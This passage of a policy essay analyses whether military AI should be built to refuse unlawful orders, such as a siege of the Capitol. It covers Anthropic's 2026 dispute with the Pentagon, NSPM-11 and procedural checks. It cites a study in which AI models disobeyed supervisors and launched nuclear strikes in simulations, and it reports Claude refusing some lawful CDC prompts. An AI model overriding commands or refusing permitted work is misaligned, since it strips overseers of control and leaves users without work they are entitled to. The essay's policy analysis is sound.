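A narrow rule would also produce fewer mistaken refusals than a general instruction to obey the law. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the software always catches it but wrongly refuses one lawful order in 100. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one. Commanders would soon treat a refusal as a fault to work around, even when it was correct. A rule about Congress would apply to so few orders that officers could take each refusal seriously.

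Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that the rule was installed and worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with missiles covered by a Cold War treaty. The treaty banned one Russian missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can partly examine how a model works, but they have no generally accepted way to prove how it will behave. Congress could require tests with thousands of mock orders, but the Pentagon could install a different version afterward.

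Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2025 study in which AI models disobeyed their supervisors' commands by launching nuclear strikes in simulations. A machine that can disobey a president might do so to use force, so designers should let it disobey only to withhold force, as Grimal and Pollard propose.

### Objections to a machine that refuses

Even a machine that recognized every unlawful order would lack a soldier's freedom to hold back when force is lawful. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could be more precise than people and follow the law better. They object that such weapons would systematically use all the force the law allowed. The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so a soldier can choose not to shoot an enemy. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom essential to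 human dignity and to keeping war humane.

The argument applies well to the order to surround the Capitol, if the order is lawful on paper. A soldier in the cordon might let a frightened senator through, or lower a rifle when someone pushed past, but a robot instructed to stop everyone would do so.

One reply is that designers can program restraint. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, and a machine could follow them more consistently than a tired soldier. This answers part of the objection, but such rules cover only situations that someone anticipated. Discretion also lets some soldiers use force that the law forbids. Shany and Shereshevsky's legal argument for human control is stronger for a cordon in an American city than for a battlefield, because they find more support for it in human rights law than in the law of war.

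A soldier who stays in the line but declines to shoot is usually using discretion that the order left him, and he has not vetoed the deployment. He disobeys if he leaves the line or lets everyone through.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), Holland Michel raises a different objection, about the person giving the order. Holland Michel argues that stopping a person from breaking the law does not enable him to comply with it. Someone whose machine blocks every illegal act can no longer choose a legal one, and is neither obeying the law nor breaking it, but doing "some third thing". This challenges a common assumption that weapons able to refuse would be an improvement. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

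This objection hardly matters for members of Congress trapped in the Capitol, because a failed siege is much better than a successful one, whatever the effect on the president's agency. It is more serious for the officers in the chain of command. A general who expects the software to catch unlawful orders has less reason to examine them himself, and may pass on an order that he would otherwise have questioned and that the software also misses.

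A passive refusal would leave the officer with more of the responsibility. The machine would warn him that the order seemed unlawful, and he would have to repeat it under his own name before the robots moved. The repeated order would be useful evidence at a trial, but the requirement would not stop an officer willing to sign. Designers therefore have to give up either some of the officer's agency or some of the machine's power to prevent a crime.

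The third objection is that whoever writes the refusal rule decides in advance which of an elected president's orders machines will refuse. If programmers or Pentagon lawyers write it, they hold a veto that voters did not give them. The rule may apply to thousands of machines at once and could outlast the people who wrote it. Grimal and Pollard mention in a footnote that some countries may want AI to make sure troops follow certain orders closely, so a government could use the same technology to prevent refusals.

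Congress could answer much of this objection by writing the rule, since the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces. A public statute would bind every president and supplier, and voters could change it through their representatives, which would make it much more legitimate than a general's private promise to his colleagues. The statute would work best with a short list of prohibited acts, because a broad command to "follow the law" would leave the decision to whoever programmed the interpretation.

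### Limits set by AI suppliers

Companies that supply AI can also restrict its use, and one such restriction led to a major dispute in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably.

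In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use." On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label lets the government exclude a company that might expose it to spying or sabotage.

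Anthropic's limits were contract terms that it could not enforce through the software, and it could not directly see how the military used Claude, so "veto power" overstates what it had. If a president had used Claude to coordinate the robots around the Capitol, Anthropic might have learned of it from the news. The terms might not have covered the operation anyway, since robots that surround a building without firing are arguably not engaged in lethal warfare.

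A refusal that comes from a model's training, by contrast, can work without the company knowing about the order. It can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the court order, Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A military unit under attack cannot wait for such a correction the way a health agency usually can.

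Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favor and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing official policy. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

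The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a different result under the other statute, ruling 2–1 on September 25 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

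On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, even though the California court ruled against the broader ban on agencies and contractors.

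Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that an unpredictable model from a distrusted supplier was reason enough to see a risk. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Judge Gregory Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A machine built to refuse an order to surround the Capitol would fit that description, and the Pentagon might exclude the company that built it unless a statute required the refusal.

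NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, restricts suppliers further. It tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets this as stopping a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

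The clause is less clear about a built-in refusal that the supplier disclosed and the Pentagon accepted before buying the system. The same memorandum requires AI to operate lawfully, which would support such a refusal. But a strict reader could argue that the supplier had kept the ability to "prevent use of" the system by building it in. In either case, the government may approve changes, so an update requested by the president could remove the refusal.

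A good reason to ban remote off switches is that a supplier, or a hacker who broke into the company, could use one to stop every unit at once, perhaps in the middle of a battle. That would be more power over operations than Schlesinger or Milley ever had. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". He was right about off switches, but Anthropic did not have one.

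Anthropic's restriction was open, unlike an official's secret veto. The Pentagon knew the terms, could argue about them and could buy from someone else, while Nixon apparently never learned of Schlesinger's instruction. The restriction also applied to kinds of use rather than to a particular president or operation. But an official usually sees the actual order and can ask the president what he means, whereas Anthropic could not see how the military used its product. A company also answers to its owners and has no public duty comparable to an officer's oath.

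Competition weakens a supplier's limits even more than dismissal weakens an official's. NSPM-11 calls for several suppliers of the most advanced models, and Hegseth told Amodei that the other suppliers had never raised the concerns Amodei had. If one company refuses to equip robots for domestic use, a competitor can take the contract. A limit set by Congress would bind every supplier, so none would lose business by respecting it.

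### Procedures that keep people in place

Congress could also keep people involved without relying on the machine to judge anything. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The provision would matter if the robots at the Capitol were about to shoot, but without firing, they could still surround the building and keep Congress from meeting. A procedure to prevent this would have to apply when armed units move, as well as when they fire.

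The table compares four such procedures. The delays are rough estimates for an order to deploy inside the United States.

| Procedure | Effect on the order to surround the Capitol | Verification or veto? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second official must confirm it | The robots wait for a second code | Verification if he confirms only that the order is genuine; veto if he may withhold his agreement | Minutes, or longer if he is hard to reach |
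| It must pass through several offices | More people see it and can advise against it | Verification if each must pass it on; veto if any may hold it | From minutes to hours |
| Different commanders control different units | The president needs several commanders to act | No formal veto, but a refusal can keep units away | Minutes to hours of coordination |
| Congress can see the logs | Members can learn who ordered what | Neither | Almost none |

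Confirmation by a second official is the simplest check to build. It resembles the proposed certification of nuclear orders and has the same weaknesses, including that the president could replace the official. Congress could make that harder by requiring the system to accept a code only from someone the Senate had confirmed, so that the president could not quickly make a loyal aide acting secretary to approve the order. Congress would also need to name deputies so that the force could still operate if the official were ill.

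For the Capitol, Congress could instead require a code from its own leaders. This would offer better protection than a code from a presidential appointee, but it would let legislators veto a military movement. A president would object that Congress makes rules for the forces but does not command them. A statute banning the cordon unless the leaders requested it would face a similar objection, although it looks more like an ordinary rule.

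Routing an order through several offices gives more people a chance to notice something wrong. An automated network could send it to the secretary, the chairman and the combatant commander at the same time, hold it for 30 minutes, and then release it unless the president withdrew it. None of them could stop the order, but they would have time to call the president, consult lawyers and tell Congress. Before this could work, Congress would have to end the president's power to choose a different route. A fixed delay would help most with an order given in anger, and very little with a siege that the president had planned for weeks.

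A half-hour delay would do little harm when robots are moving through Washington, unless a mob is already at the doors, but it is unacceptable when a missile is approaching a ship. Any such law would therefore need an exception for immediate defense. A president might then claim that the siege was an act of defense. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the exception to fire against an attack in progress, which would not cover moving units into position around a legislature.

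How much protection separate control of units provides depends on how many units the president needs. Suppose the president orders robots to surround the Capitol, and four commanders each control a quarter of them. Each commander has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the operation takes all four units, the president succeeds 41 percent of the time. If any three are enough, he succeeds 82 percent of the time, slightly more often than the 80 percent he would have with one commander in charge of all the robots. If any two are enough, he succeeds 97 percent of the time.

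Dividing the force among several commanders can make the president's task easier, because he can work around one who refuses. It protects Congress only if he needs every unit, or if the commanders who refuse would also block the others. Spare units matter whatever the exact chance of refusal. Limiting the number of armed robots near Washington would therefore protect Congress more than adding another layer of commanders.

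Logs cause almost no delay because nobody has to read them before the order goes ahead. In a siege of the Capitol, the targeting records in the Senate's defense bill would come too late, because members of Congress could already see the robots outside. It would be more useful to record changes to the command network, such as a new route for orders, the transfer of a confirmation code to a different official, or the removal of a refusal rule. A president planning a siege might have to make those changes days in advance.

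The executive branch should not hold the only copy of these records, because the people who removed a rule could also delete the record of its removal. Congress could require the network to report each change immediately to the leaders of the armed services committees, with classified details protected. The leaders could not reverse a change themselves, but they could question the secretary, go to court or warn the public before the robots moved.
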